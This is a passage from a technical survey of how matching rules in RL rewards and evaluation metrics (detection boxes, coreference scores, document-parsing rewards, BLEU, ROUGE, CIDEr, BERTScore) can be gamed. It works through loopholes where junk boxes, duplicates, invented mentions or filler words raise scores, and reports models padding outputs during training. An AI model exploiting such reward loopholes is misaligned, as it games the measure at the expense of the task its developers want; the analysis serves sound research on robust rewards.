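limited to the range from 0 to 1. Q is the total quality of the pairs, "missed" is the number of reference items without a partner, and "false" is the number of predictions without one. The weights a and b are both 0 by default, and the paper doesn't state which values the team used in training.

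Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-R1*, add a recall term and a precision term:

T/m + (total IoU of the valid pairs)/M.

A pair is valid if its IoU reaches a threshold, and T is the number of valid pairs. In the first phase of training, this threshold is 0.5. To widen the gap between good and bad results, the program also changes any recall or IoU below 0.5 to 0 and any at or above 0.75 to 1. In the second phase, the validity threshold and the lower cutoff both rise to 0.75, and the upper cutoff rises to 0.9. It is unclear from the paper whether M counts all predictions or only the matched ones.

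Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Artemis*, multiply several quantities instead. Their detection reward is

(overlap + label accuracy + F1)/3 × min(n, m)/max(n, m) × (1 − missed/m).

The overlap measure here is generalised IoU (GIoU). The GIoU of two boxes equals their ordinary IoU minus the fraction of their smallest enclosing box that neither covers, so it falls towards −1 as they move apart.

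In *EmbodiedMind*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models to plan tasks for robots, using an "F1-IoU joint reward" for boxes. That name could describe more than one formula. F1 multiplied by the mean IoU of the matches is exactly soft F1, because (2T/(n + m)) × (S/T) = 2S/(n + m). The plain average of F1 and the mean IoU would be more lenient, since five junk boxes in the dog example would lower it only from 0.90 to 0.70.

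### One example under all of them

This table gives each reward as a share of its maximum. It leaves out points for following the output format, except in the row for HOI-R1's whole reward. For HOI-R1, each box stands for a person and an object together, and the junk pairs have valid names that don't occur in the reference list. For Artemis, a box counts as a match only if it overlaps a dog. The Vision-R1 values are for its first phase.

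| Reward | Two good boxes | Plus a copy | Plus one junk box | Plus five junk boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft F1, for comparison | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| VisionReasoner | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Vision-R1, if M counts all predictions | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Vision-R1, if M counts only predictions with a partner | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| HOI-R1, overlap term | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
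| HOI-R1, whole reward | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| MedMO, no penalties | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| MedMO, both penalties at 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Artemis | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Technical drawings, main reward | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.14 |

The figures for technical drawings come from these steps:

1. With two good boxes the stated total is 2 instead of 3, so the count reward is ½(1 − 1/3) = 0.33. The box reward is 2/3, and the average is 0.50.
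2. With a third box the total is right, so the count reward is 1. The box reward is still 2/3, because the longer list still has three items. The average is 0.83.
3. With five junk boxes the total is 7. The error of 4 is larger than the true count, so the count reward is 0. The box reward is 2/7, and the average is 0.14.

MedMO takes more work, because a pair's quality depends on distance as well as overlap. With g for GIoU, and d for the summed coordinate differences divided by twice the picture's diagonal (at most 1), the quality is

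(5(1 − d) + g + 1)/7.

1. Each perfect box has a quality of 1, so the reward for the two good boxes is 2/3 = 0.67.
2. The junk box in the middle is 450 pixels away from the missed dog's box in each of the four coordinates. So d = 1,800/2,828 = 0.64, g is −0.93, and the quality is 0.27.
3. Hungarian matching pairs this box with the missed dog, since both are free. The reward becomes 2.27/3 = 0.76.
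4. The other four junk boxes have no partner, and without penalties they change nothing.

### Junk that takes the place of a missed object

A junk box can raise MedMO's reward because the matching has no threshold. According to the paper's appendix, the algorithm always returns min(n, m) pairs, where n and m are the lengths of the two lists. So as long as the generated list is shorter than the reference list, any new box is matched to a reference box and gets some credit for being in the same image.

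A box that touches the missed dog's reference box without overlapping it has a quality of 0.81, so the credit can be large. Several guesses also do better than one, because the algorithm can match whichever is closest.

The penalty for missed items makes this worse. The program counts a reference item as missed only if it has no partner, so the junk box cancels the penalty for the dog the model missed. With both weights at 0.3 (a value chosen for illustration), the junk box raises the reward by 0.19 instead of 0.09. A team that raised the weight a because its model was missing lesions would also increase the reward for junk boxes. The penalty for false boxes doesn't prevent this, since it applies only when the list is longer than the reference list.

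A minimum overlap threshold would fix both problems. If the program dropped pairs below the threshold before counting, as Falcon Perception-HD's does, the junk box would count as a false positive and the dog as missed.

Giving credit for distance still makes sense, because MedMO's average IoU on chest X-rays was 8.8% before this training, and a model that is usually far off learns little from a reward that is zero for every box that misses. EviRover's low threshold served a similar purpose. But MedMO could keep the distance credit and still count a pair as found only when the boxes overlap.

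MedMO's reward has another gap: it is always 0.5 on images with nothing to find, whatever the model draws. An empty answer therefore scores the same as one with ten false lesions, so a model trained with GRPO can't learn anything about false alarms from these images through this reward.

VisionReasoner's tests are thresholds, so an extra box far from any object gets no credit. But the thresholds are fixed pixel distances, so a duplicate box can get credit when objects are small. If two birds are 20 pixels apart and the model has found only one, a copy of that box passes the centre-point test for the other bird and gets a third of the credit for it.

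### Paying for the right number of boxes

In the rewards for Artemis and technical drawings, an extra box helps by correcting the length of the list. Artemis multiplies by min(n, m)/max(n, m), which is 2/3 for two boxes and 1 for three. F1 drops when the third box is junk, but the multiplier more than makes up for it:

- two good boxes: 0.93 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.41
- with a third, useless box: 0.89 × 1 × 2/3 = 0.59

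If Artemis's program counts every Hungarian pair as a match, as MedMO's does, the last factor also rises to 1 and the reward with the junk box is about 0.67. In either case, adding the box raises the reward. VLM-R1's length factor didn't have this effect because it only lowered the reward of lists that were too long. Artemis also penalizes lists that are too short, and a model can reduce that penalty by adding either a real object or an invented one.

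The drawing reward creates the same incentive more directly. Suppose the model counts three doors in a plan but can locate only two. If it states a total of three and gives two boxes, the mismatch sets the box reward to zero and the average reward is 0.50, the same as if it had stated a total of two. If it states three and invents a third box, the average is 0.83. The recount on enlarged quarters can change this gain by only about 0.05 in either direction.

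Li and colleagues introduced the box reward because a model can get the total right but the locations wrong, for instance by missing one door and counting an unrelated symbol. A reward for the total alone would give that answer full marks. The box reward gives it less, but still scores it well above the answer with only the two correct boxes.

The trained model learned a good deal about locations. Its average IoU on questions with reference boxes rose from 8.9% to 35.8%, compared with 16.5% after supervised fine-tuning on the same data. Over all questions, the share of exact totals rose from 49.3% to 54.3%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 46.4%. So the reward didn't only teach the model to pad its lists. These figures can't rule out some padding, however, because the box score divides by the length of the longer list, so an invented box doesn't lower the score while the model's list is shorter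 than the reference list.

In models without this training, higher counting accuracy also doesn't always come with more accurate locations. Gemini-3.8-Flash had the best exact-count accuracy, 59.3%, but an average IoU of 30.2%. GPT-5.6-sol counted correctly on 54.1% of questions and had an average IoU of 42.5%.

### HOI-R1's defence against copies

Chen and colleagues explain that they divide the overlap by m because there can't be more pairs than reference items. That keeps the term at or below 1, but extra predictions don't lower it. Their other terms protect against extras.

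The program compares each prediction with the earlier ones. If its boxes overlap an earlier prediction's boxes by more than half, the program computes no further rewards for it. The stated purpose is "to avoid reward hacking by duplicated boxes". In the example, a copy adds nothing to the reward, and it lowers the reward only once the list is longer than the reference list.

The rule doesn't stop junk pairs with boxes in new places. The format term gives up to 0.2 for new boxes, 0.2 for a valid object name and 0.2 for valid verbs, before dividing by the length of the longer list. With two of three interactions right, the whole reward is 2.60 out of 3.80. Adding a junk pair with valid but wrong names raises it to 2.80. If the names match those of the missed interaction, the reward rises to 3.47, because the label terms compare only names, not box positions.

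The rule can also penalize correct answers. As printed, it requires both the person's box and the object's box to be new. If someone sits on a chair and holds a cup, the two correct predictions have different object boxes but the same person box, so the second would count as a duplicate.

### Vision-R1 and the growing lists

The loopholes described so far follow from the formulas, and the papers don't report that a model used them. Zhan and colleagues do report padding during training. They applied their reward to Griffon-G-7B, a vision-language model that was already good at detection, and varied when the stricter limits took effect. These are the results on COCO.

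| Stricter limits begin | mAP | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 40.2 | 52.2 |
| After a third of training | 41.5 | 54.6 |
| Halfway through | 42.1 | 54.2 |
| Never | 39.9 | 56.7 |

Without the stricter limits, the model found the most objects but had a lower mAP than before training. The team attributes this to the model drawing many lower-quality boxes. The paper doesn't give the number of boxes per image, but such padding would raise recall and lower mAP.

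The formula allows it. If M counts all n predictions and P is the current precision term, a guess that would be a perfect match with probability p raises the expected reward when

p > P × m/(n + m + 1).

Ignoring the adjustments at the upper and lower limits, the cutoff for a list as long as the reference list is close to half of P, much as under F1. For a list twice as long, it is a third of P, so each extra box lowers the cutoff for the next one. If M counts only predictions with a partner, boxes beyond the m-th carry no penalty.

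Another of the team's experiments suggests that M may count only matched boxes. When the team removed the recall term, they added a reward for predicting exactly the right number of boxes, to keep the model from "continuously generating redundant outputs". If the precision term divided by all predicted boxes, redundant boxes would already lower it.

The stricter limits reduce the reward for a poor box but don't penalize it directly, and they can even encourage guessing. In the dog example, the recall of 2/3 is below the new limit of 0.75, so it becomes 0. Finding the third dog then raises the recall term from 0 to 1, instead of from 2/3 to 1. If M counts all predictions, the guess now needs only about a 25% chance of being right to be worth making, down from 50%. However, a correct guess now requires an IoU of at least 0.75 instead of 0.5, so fewer guesses will qualify.

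A weaker model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, improved less with the stricter limits. Its mAP rose from 17.7 to 26.6 without them, but only to 23.3 when they began halfway through training. In the team's sample pictures, training also removed redundant boxes that the model had drawn before. The same formula therefore seems to have led one model to add poor boxes and another to drop useless ones, depending on what each could already do.

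Padding also appeared in Artemis. For prompts that ask for one particular object, the model first lists the objects it considers relevant, with boxes, and then answers. The reward for this list gives 0.8 for the object in question and divides the remaining 0.2 among the others in the annotation. Hungarian matching prevents two boxes from earning credit for the same object, but the reward doesn't penalize extra boxes. Sun and colleagues write that the model tended to produce many candidates during training and that the poor ones made training less stable. They responded by giving credit only to candidates with an IoU of at least 0.8 and a close match in wording. As in Vision-R1, poor candidates then earn no credit but are not penalized.

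### What the teams tested

Most of these papers compare a model before and after training, or remove a whole term from the reward. These comparisons can show whether a reward is useful, but not whether the matching or the denominator matters.

Zhan and colleagues compared two criteria for matching boxes. Pairing by position alone gave an mAP of 42.1 and an average recall of 54.2, while pairing by position and label gave 41.9 and 53.4. The team suggests the difference was small because the model rarely mislabels objects. Both versions used the Hungarian algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show how greedy or best-match pairing would have performed.

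Liu and colleagues tested only the speed of their matching. For 30 objects, computing all the similarities at once reduced the time from 2 milliseconds to half a millisecond. Their reward against repetition applies to sentences in the model's reasoning, not to boxes. After training, the model counted correctly on 70.7% of the test pictures in one benchmark, up from 53.1%. That makes runaway padding unlikely, but we can't tell from these totals whether the model fills a short list with boxes that match no object, because doing so would bring the total closer to the right count.

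After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning in *HOI-R1*, mAP was 13.3 with the full reward, 9.6 without the overlap term, and 12.5 without the label terms. *HOI-R1* did not test a reward that divides the overlap by the length of the longer list.

Deria and colleagues report that the whole reinforcement learning stage raised IoU by 4.5 points on chest X-rays and by 0.4 points each on CT lesions and bacteria. The rewards in that stage also covered labels and answer length, so the box reward may not account for all the gains.

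Artemis's ablations switch entire rewards on and off, but its COCO results can be compared with those of Perception-R1, an earlier model trained by reinforcement learning, with every box given a confidence of 1. Artemis had higher average recall (46.6 against 41.2) but slightly lower mAP (31.0 against 31.9). Longer lists with more false boxes could explain this, but looser boxes could explain it equally well, since Artemis was ahead at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and behind at 0.75.

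## Splitting and merging in coreference resolution and document parsing

In coreference resolution and document parsing, much of the task is deciding where one item ends and the next begins, which a model rarely has to do when it lists objects. A model can find all the right content but divide it differently from the reference.

Coreference resolution groups the expressions in a text, called mentions, that name the same thing. In "The committee said it would publish its report", the mentions "the committee", "it" and "its" belong together. The items to match are these groups of mentions. A system splits a group if it treats "the committee" and "it" as two different things. It merges two groups if the system takes "it" to mean the report.

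### Links, mentions and groups

Researchers have long used three scores for this task. The oldest, MUC, comes from the Message Understanding Conferences of the 1990s and counts links. Connecting a group of g mentions takes g − 1 links. If the system's output breaks reference group k into p(k) pieces, then

recall = Σ(|k| − p(k)) / Σ(|k| − 1),

where |k| is the number of mentions in the group. Precision is the same calculation with the two lists swapped.

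B-cubed scores each mention separately. A mention's precision is the share of its predicted group that belongs with it, and its recall is the share of its reference group that the system put with it. The metric averages both over all mentions, so it can compare one predicted group with several reference groups.

Luo (2005), in *A Performance Metric for Coreference Resolution*, objected to this reuse and introduced CEAF, which aligns groups one-to-one to maximize total similarity. In the mention-based version, similarity is the number of shared mentions. Dividing the total by the number of generated mentions gives precision, and dividing it by the number of reference mentions gives recall. In the entity-based version, similarity is twice the number of shared mentions divided by the two groups' combined size. The entity-based F1 equals soft F1 under Hungarian matching, with groups as the items.

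Luo's first algorithm was greedy, and he noted that it only approximated the best alignment. Later versions use the Hungarian algorithm.

### Twelve mentions in three groups

Luo compared the scores on a text with twelve mentions, whose true groups contain 5, 2 and 5. The table gives F1 for four possible outputs. The last column shows a newer score, LEA, calculated from its formula for the same outputs.

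| Output | MUC | B-cubed | CEAF, mention-based | CEAF, entity-based | LEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group of 2 merged with a group of 5 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| The two groups of 5 merged | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Everything in one group | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Every mention alone | 0 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0 |

The scores for the output that puts everything in one group work out as follows:

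1. The reference needs 4 + 1 + 4 = 9 links and the output has 11. All nine reference links survive, so MUC recall is 1, precision is 9/11 and F1 is 18/20 = 0.90.
2. Every mention is together with its whole reference group, so B-cubed recall is 1. Ten mentions have a precision of 5/12 and two have 2/12, which averages 0.375. F1 is 0.55.
3. CEAF can align the one predicted group with only one reference group. They share five mentions, so mention-based precision and recall are both 5/12, or 0.42.

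When each of the twelve mentions is in its own group, there are no links to count, so MUC precision is undefined and is usually scored as 0. B-cubed precision is 1, because no mention is grouped with a wrong one, but recall is 0.25. CEAF matches three of the twelve single-mention groups to the three reference groups, for a score of 3/12.

MUC gives the same score to the first two outputs, since each has one wrong link, although the second mixes up ten mentions instead of seven. It is also lenient towards merging in general. Moosavi and Strube (2016), in *Which Coreference Evaluation Metric Do You Trust?*, put all the true mentions of a standard test set into a single group and got a MUC score of 87.9 out of 100, while one of the best systems of the time scored 72.6. The reference groups there average more than four mentions, so most of the links that connect everything are links the reference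 needs anyway. (The trick requires knowing the true mentions. With mentions that a program had found, merging everything scored only 44.3.)

An experiment by Luo gives an idea of what optimising for MUC would do. He varied a setting that made a coreference system produce more or fewer groups:

| Groups produced | MUC | CEAF, mention-based |
|---|---|---|
| 561 | 0.851 | 0.750 |
| 483 | 0.857 | 0.768 |
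| 403 | 0.865 | 0.741 |
| 113 | 0.902 | 0.445 |

The CEAF score peaked at 483 groups, close to the true number. The MUC score peaked at 113, so a developer who tuned the system on MUC would have chosen the version that merged the most. The tuning involved only one adjustable number and no reinforcement learning.

### The case against one-to-one alignment

CEAF prevents one large group from being credited several times, but it can also ignore correct decisions. Moosavi and Strube, who attribute this objection to Denis and Baldridge, illustrate it with a news text that refers to the American administration eight times. One system finds all eight mentions but splits them into two groups of four. The first group contains the name and three uses of "it", and the second contains four forms of "they". Another system returns only the first group.

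The first system's output contains everything in the second's, plus four more mentions with correct links between them, but it scores lower on mention-based CEAF, at 0.50 against 0.67. CEAF can align only one of the first system's two groups with the reference group, so the four mentions in the other count as false positives. The first system scores higher on both MUC (0.92 against 0.60) and B-cubed (0.67 against 0.40).

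This is a fault in a benchmark, but training a model on the score would not necessarily lead it to leave mentions out. Suppose a model has two groups of four mentions and estimates a probability p that they name the same thing. Its expected CEAF is 0.5 + 0.5p if it merges them and 1 − 0.5p if it keeps them apart. The higher of these is always at least 0.75, while dropping a group gives 0.67 whether or not the two belong together. Dropping a group beats merging or separating them wrongly, which gives 0.5, but the model doesn't know in advance which choice is wrong.

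Moosavi and Strube propose LEA, the link-based entity-aware metric, which has no alignment step. It counts every pair of mentions within a group as a link, so a group of g mentions has g(g − 1)/2 links. Each reference group is scored by the share of its links that appear in any predicted group, and recall is the average of these scores, weighted by group size. Precision is calculated the same way with the two lists swapped. A mention that stands alone in the reference has one link, to itself, which the system gets right by also leaving that mention alone.

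In the news example, each group of four preserves 6 of the 28 links, so LEA is 0.60 for the fuller output and 0.35 for the shorter one. Splitting still lowers the LEA score, and an even split lowers it more than an uneven one. Breaking a group of 20 into 18 and 2 preserves 154 of its 190 links, whereas two groups of 10 preserve only 90. MUC counts one missing link for either split.

### Repeated and invented mentions

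Each mention should belong to only one group, but software can repeat a mention by accident, for instance when a pronoun and the phrase consisting only of that pronoun are both listed as candidates. Moosavi and Strube cite Luo and Pradhan's warning that B-cubed gives credit for every repetition.

Suppose the reference group is {a, b, c, d, e} and the system returns {a, b, c} and {d, e}. Adding c to the second group as well raises B-cubed from 0.68 to 0.84. Mention-based CEAF falls from 0.60 to 0.55, because the output is longer but still gets credit for only one group.

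Moosavi and Strube write that repeated mentions are not a problem for LEA because it gives credit for links instead of mentions. That is true if the extra copy is grouped with the wrong mentions, but in this example LEA rises from 0.57 to 0.75. A complete second copy of a correct group would raise the score more, because the formula sums links over all predicted groups and would count each link twice. Recall could then reach 2, much as precision can exceed 1 in Rex-Omni's reward for boxes. A scoring program can prevent this by deleting repeated mentions first.

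A scoring rule can also reward invented mentions. *Evaluation Metrics For End-to-End Coreference Resolution Systems* (Cai and Strube, 2010) examines versions of B-cubed adapted for systems that must find the mentions themselves. In one example, the reference is {a, b} and the system returns {a, b, d}, where d is not a real mention. One version gives this output a score of 0.715. If the system also returns three more invented mentions, each in a group of its own, the score rises to 0.875. This version gives an invented mention that stands alone a precision of 1, so enough of them would bring the score close to 1.

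Before scoring, their correction deletes invented mentions that stand alone, so they don't affect the score. An invented mention counts as an error if the system has linked it to another mention. The correction also adds each missed mention to the output as a group of its own.

On real data, Cai and Strube ran the same coreference method with two programs for finding mentions. The first returned 8,387 mentions, about half of them real, and the second returned 4,956, of which 85% were real. The flawed version of B-cubed scored the two almost equally, at 74.0 and 73.9, even though the first program returned more than 4,000 false mentions. The corrected version gave 70.8 and 73.9, and the second program also scored higher on MUC.

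Real mentions can also serve as padding. Moosavi and Strube added 1,350 pairs of mentions to the output of a leading system. The mentions were real ones that the system had missed, but the two in each pair named different things. MUC correctly fell, from 72.6 to 69.4, but B-cubed rose from 60.5 to 62.2 and entity-based CEAF rose from 57.1 to 58.4.

Hungarian matching did not prevent this, because a group with one right mention still gets partial credit. A wrong pair that includes one member of an unmatched group of two has a similarity of 2 × 1/(2 + 2) = 0.5. By the half-F1 condition, when the score is 0.57, adding a group with a similarity above 0.29 raises it. When the mentions formed 283 larger wrong groups instead, B-cubed rose further, to 64.6, but entity-based CEAF fell slightly.

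These effects can change a ranking. A 2012 competition scored entries by the average of MUC, B-cubed and entity-based CEAF. Two entries had 1,850 and 1,735 true mentions with no correct link, yet both finished above an entry with 757 such mentions. Scoring with LEA reverses that order.

Clark and Manning used B-cubed as a training signal in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mention-Ranking Coreference Models* (2016). For each mention, their model chose one earlier mention to link it to, or none. A loss that penalized each wrong link according to how much it would lower the score worked better than REINFORCE. *End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Coreference Resolution* (2019) extended the approach to a model that finds the mentions itself. Models of this type cannot put a mention into two groups, because each mention has at most one link back. A language model that writes out its groups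 as text can list a mention in more than one group, so the loopholes for repeated mentions would matter more if it were trained on B-cubed or LEA.

### When a paragraph comes out as two

Document parsing turns an image of a page into structured text, with headings, tables and formulas marked and everything in reading order. If the items are paragraphs, the usual similarity is based on edit distance, the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Dividing this by the longer text's length and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1.

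Suppose a page has five paragraphs of 400 characters each, and a model transcribes every character correctly but splits one paragraph into parts of 300 and 100 characters. The longer part has a similarity of 0.75, so the splitting penalty derived earlier lowers soft F1 to 2 × 4.75/11 = 0.86, even though a reader might not notice the difference.

OmniDocBench, a benchmark that Ouyang and colleagues introduced in 2024, allows for differences in how text is divided into paragraphs. Its program first accepts pairs of paragraphs that are similar enough. It then checks whether any remaining paragraph looks like part of another. If so, it joins neighbouring paragraphs as long as this improves the fit. It can join paragraphs in either the parser's output or the reference, so a split and a merge both get close to full marks. As a result, the text score does not measure whether the paragraph breaks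 are right.

### Infinity-Parser's three rewards

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Infinity-Parser*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to parse documents using GRPO, with eight outputs per page and 43,000 training documents. Their program matches predicted and reference paragraphs with the Hungarian algorithm and adds up three terms:

- **Edit:** the similarity of the text, as defined above.
- **Count:** 1 − |n − m|/m, where n and m are the numbers of predicted and reference paragraphs.
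- **Order:** 1 minus the share of paragraph pairs that are in the wrong order.

The paper describes the edit term in two ways. In the formula, it compares the whole output with the whole reference text, but in the explanation, it averages the similarity over matched paragraphs only. The table below shows how this choice affects what the reward encourages for the page with five paragraphs. Totals are shares of the maximum and assume that two unrelated paragraphs have a similarity of 0.25.

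| Change to a perfect output | Soft F1 | Infinity-Parser, matched paragraphs | Infinity-Parser, whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph split into 300 and 100 characters | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Two paragraphs merged | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| One paragraph left out | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| One left out, and a copy of another put in its place | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If the edit term covers only matched paragraphs, leaving out a fifth of the page lowers the score less than adding a line break. The average over matches excludes the missing paragraph, so only the count term falls. Comparing the whole text corrects this.

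Under either reading, a model that has missed a paragraph can raise its reward by repeating another one, because the copy restores the right count and slightly resembles the missing text. The rewards for Artemis and technical drawings, which also give credit for a list of the right length, create the same incentive. Soft F1 instead falls from 0.89 to 0.85 when the copy is added.

The count term matters just as much for extra paragraphs. In the printed formula, each paragraph beyond the m-th subtracts 1/m, with no lower limit. But in the explanation, the count covers only matched paragraphs, which can never exceed m. If the program works that way and also averages the edit term over matches, a perfect page followed by twenty invented paragraphs still gets full marks.

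### What the count and order terms added

Wang and colleagues tested the terms by adding them one at a time. The table shows errors on OmniDocBench. The last column averages only the text recognition errors, over nine types of page.

| Training | English pages | Chinese pages | Nine page types |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.220 | 0.265 | 0.183 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.159 |
| Reinforcement learning, edit term only | 0.169 | 0.224 | 0.156 |
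| Edit and count | 0.159 | 0.200 | 0.112 |
| Edit, count and order | 0.141 | 0.197 | 0.104 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then all three terms | 0.163 | 0.195 | 0.092 |

The count term reduced text errors by more than a quarter. Because OmniDocBench allows for splits and merges, better paragraph breaks alone should not have reduced errors that much. The term probably also trained the model not to skip or repeat text. One sample page fits this explanation. On it, the original model left out titles and repeated content, the fine-tuned model still repeated content, and the model trained with the reward did neither.

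In an earlier version of the paper, Wang and colleagues ran the same comparison with 22,000 documents. The average error over English and Chinese pages was 0.287 with the edit term alone, 0.280 with the count term added, and 0.260 with all three terms. Both additions helped again, but this time order contributed more than count, so the size of each effect is uncertain. Neither version compares Hungarian matching with another rule or reports how often the trained model repeats or omits a paragraph.

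### Counting smaller units

Strict one-to-one matching penalizes harmless differences in how a model divides its output, while a tolerant rule can give credit to output that repeats or omits content. One way to reduce this conflict is to count units smaller than the item. In coreference resolution, LEA counts links instead of groups, and the equivalent in document parsing is to compare characters over the whole page.

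*Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the successor model, whose document reward joins the text in reading order and scores it by edit distance, without a separate order term. On the page with five paragraphs, splitting a paragraph barely lowers the similarity, but adding a second copy of one lowers it from 1 to 1 − 400/2,400 = 0.83.

But whole-page comparison penalizes differences in order, which can be as arbitrary as paragraph breaks. A magazine page may have a sidebar that readers can read before or after the main article. If the sidebar is one of the five paragraphs and the model puts it first when the reference has it last, correcting this takes about 400 deletions and 400 insertions. The similarity is then about 0.60, compared with 0.80 if the model omits the sidebar. A model trained on this score alone would do better to omit the sidebar unless it had at least an even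 chance of guessing where the reference puts it.

Another option is to avoid matching. olmOCR-Bench checks simple facts about each page, such as whether a particular sentence appears in the output. Wang and colleagues report a score of 82.5 for Infinity-Parser on this benchmark, and the more accurate version of its successor reached 87.6. Paragraph breaks don't affect a check for a sentence, but neither does repeating the sentence, so a reward made only of such checks would need a separate penalty for repetition.

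## Repetition and padding in summaries, captions and factual claims

The word is the smallest unit of running text that a program can easily match. The oldest automatic scores for translations and summaries match words or short runs of words, and their designers soon had to deal with repetition and padding.

### Word counts as a matching rule

Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 to score machine translations. It starts from precision, the share of the translation's words that also occur in a reference translation. Suppose the reference is "The cat is on the mat" and the translation is "the the the the the the the". Every word of the translation occurs in the reference, so plain precision is 7/7. BLEU therefore clips the counts, so that a word earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs there twice, so the clipped precision is 2/7.

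Clipping amounts to one-to-one matching. Two words are either the same or different, so every similarity is 0 or 1, and greedy and Hungarian matching find the same number of pairs. BLEU applies clipping to runs of one to four words, called n-grams, and combines the four precisions. Since precision favours short outputs, BLEU also lowers the score of translations that are too short.

*ROUGE* (2004) introduced a family of scores that count the words and word sequences a summary shares with human-written ones. The basic version measures recall, so extra words don't lower the score, and a summary that copied the whole article would score very well. Researchers now often report an F1 version, which penalizes extra length.

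*CIDEr* (2014) scores image captions by their n-grams and gives more weight to those that are rare in the dataset. The score is the cosine of the angle between the caption's weighted counts and the reference's. Under this formula, a long caption that repeated a few safe words could score higher than it deserved, so the paper also proposed a version called CIDEr-D, with three changes to make gaming harder:

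1. Words must match in their exact form, so "dog" no longer matches "dogs".
2. The program multiplies the score by e^(−d²/72), where d is the difference in length between the caption and the reference. A difference of six words reduces the score to 61% of its value.
3. The program clips the counts, as BLEU does.

The third change stops a model from getting around the second by repeating safe words until its caption has the right length. The following table shows this for a reference of twelve different words. The scores are calculated from single words only, with equal weights, and omit a constant factor of 10.

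| Caption | Length factor only | Length factor and clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Six correct words | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| The same six words twice | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Six correct words and six wrong ones | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Clipping makes repetition a bad strategy, but padding with different words still raises the score because it brings the caption up to the expected length. Very common words work best as padding because they have low weight and hardly affect the cosine. The rewards for Artemis and technical drawings had the same weakness, with invented boxes as the padding.

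*CIDEr-R* (2021) changes the length factor because the original penalizes a six-word difference equally for short and long references. CIDEr-R instead divides d² by the square of the reference's length, and adds a separate penalty for repetition. A six-word shortfall then reduces the length factor to 0.78 for a twelve-word reference and to 0.99 for a sixty-word one.

### Training a summarizer on ROUGE

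Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a small network to summarize news articles, using a ROUGE score as the reward. For each article, the model sampled one summary and wrote another by always choosing the most probable word. Training reinforced the sampled summary if it scored higher than the other.

The reward was ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the two texts share. Five people rated each of 100 summaries per model from 1 to 10, without knowing which model had written it.

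| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both objectives combined | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Reinforcement learning gave the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and the least readable summaries. Their most common fault was a string of fragments at the end. One summary of a motor-racing story finished with "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." and still scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the supervised model's summary of the same article.

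The half-F1 condition helps explain these fragments. At an F1 of 0.4, a word is worth adding if it has more than about a 20% chance of matching. Words like "in" and "and" occur in many news summaries, so they can be worth adding even when they aren't part of a sentence.

Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of neighbouring words, as the reward. The summaries then almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off mid-sentence. Their models' ROUGE-2 scores were about 0.16, so if the reward was the F1 version, adding a word pair raised the expected reward whenever the pair had more than about an 8% chance of matching.

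We can't tell from these summaries whether the reward encouraged repetition, because the program prevented the model from repeating any three-word sequence at test time. Adding the supervised objective back solved the readability problem by keeping the model's output close to ordinary prose. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) later argued that using ROUGE as both the reward and the evaluation probably amplifies ROUGE's flaws.

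### Repetition when words match by meaning

Exact word matching gives no credit for synonyms. BERTScore and MoverScore, both from 2019, compare embeddings instead, but they pair the words differently.

BERTScore is a best-match score, so several words in the output can match the same reference word. MoverScore treats each text as a fixed amount of mass spread over its words, and moves the mass of one text onto the other in the way that minimizes the total distance the mass travels. A word can split its mass between several words in the other text, but no word can receive more than its own mass.

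Suppose the reference is "dogs chase cats" and the output is "dogs chase birds". Identical words have a similarity of 1, "birds" and "cats" have 0.4, and all other pairs have 0. The table shows how the scores change when the model repeats the two correct words or the whole sentence. The MoverScore row gives the average similarity of the moved mass, with every word weighted equally.

| Score | dogs chase birds | dogs chase dogs chase birds | dogs chase birds dogs chase birds |
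|---|---|---|---|
| Plain word precision | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Clipped word precision, as in BLEU | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| MoverScore | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

BERTScore rises in the middle column because both extra words match words in the reference perfectly, which raises precision from 0.80 to 0.88. Under MoverScore, "dogs" and "chase" now each have two fifths of the output's mass, but the matching reference words can take only a third each. The surplus has to go to "cats", where it adds nothing to the score.

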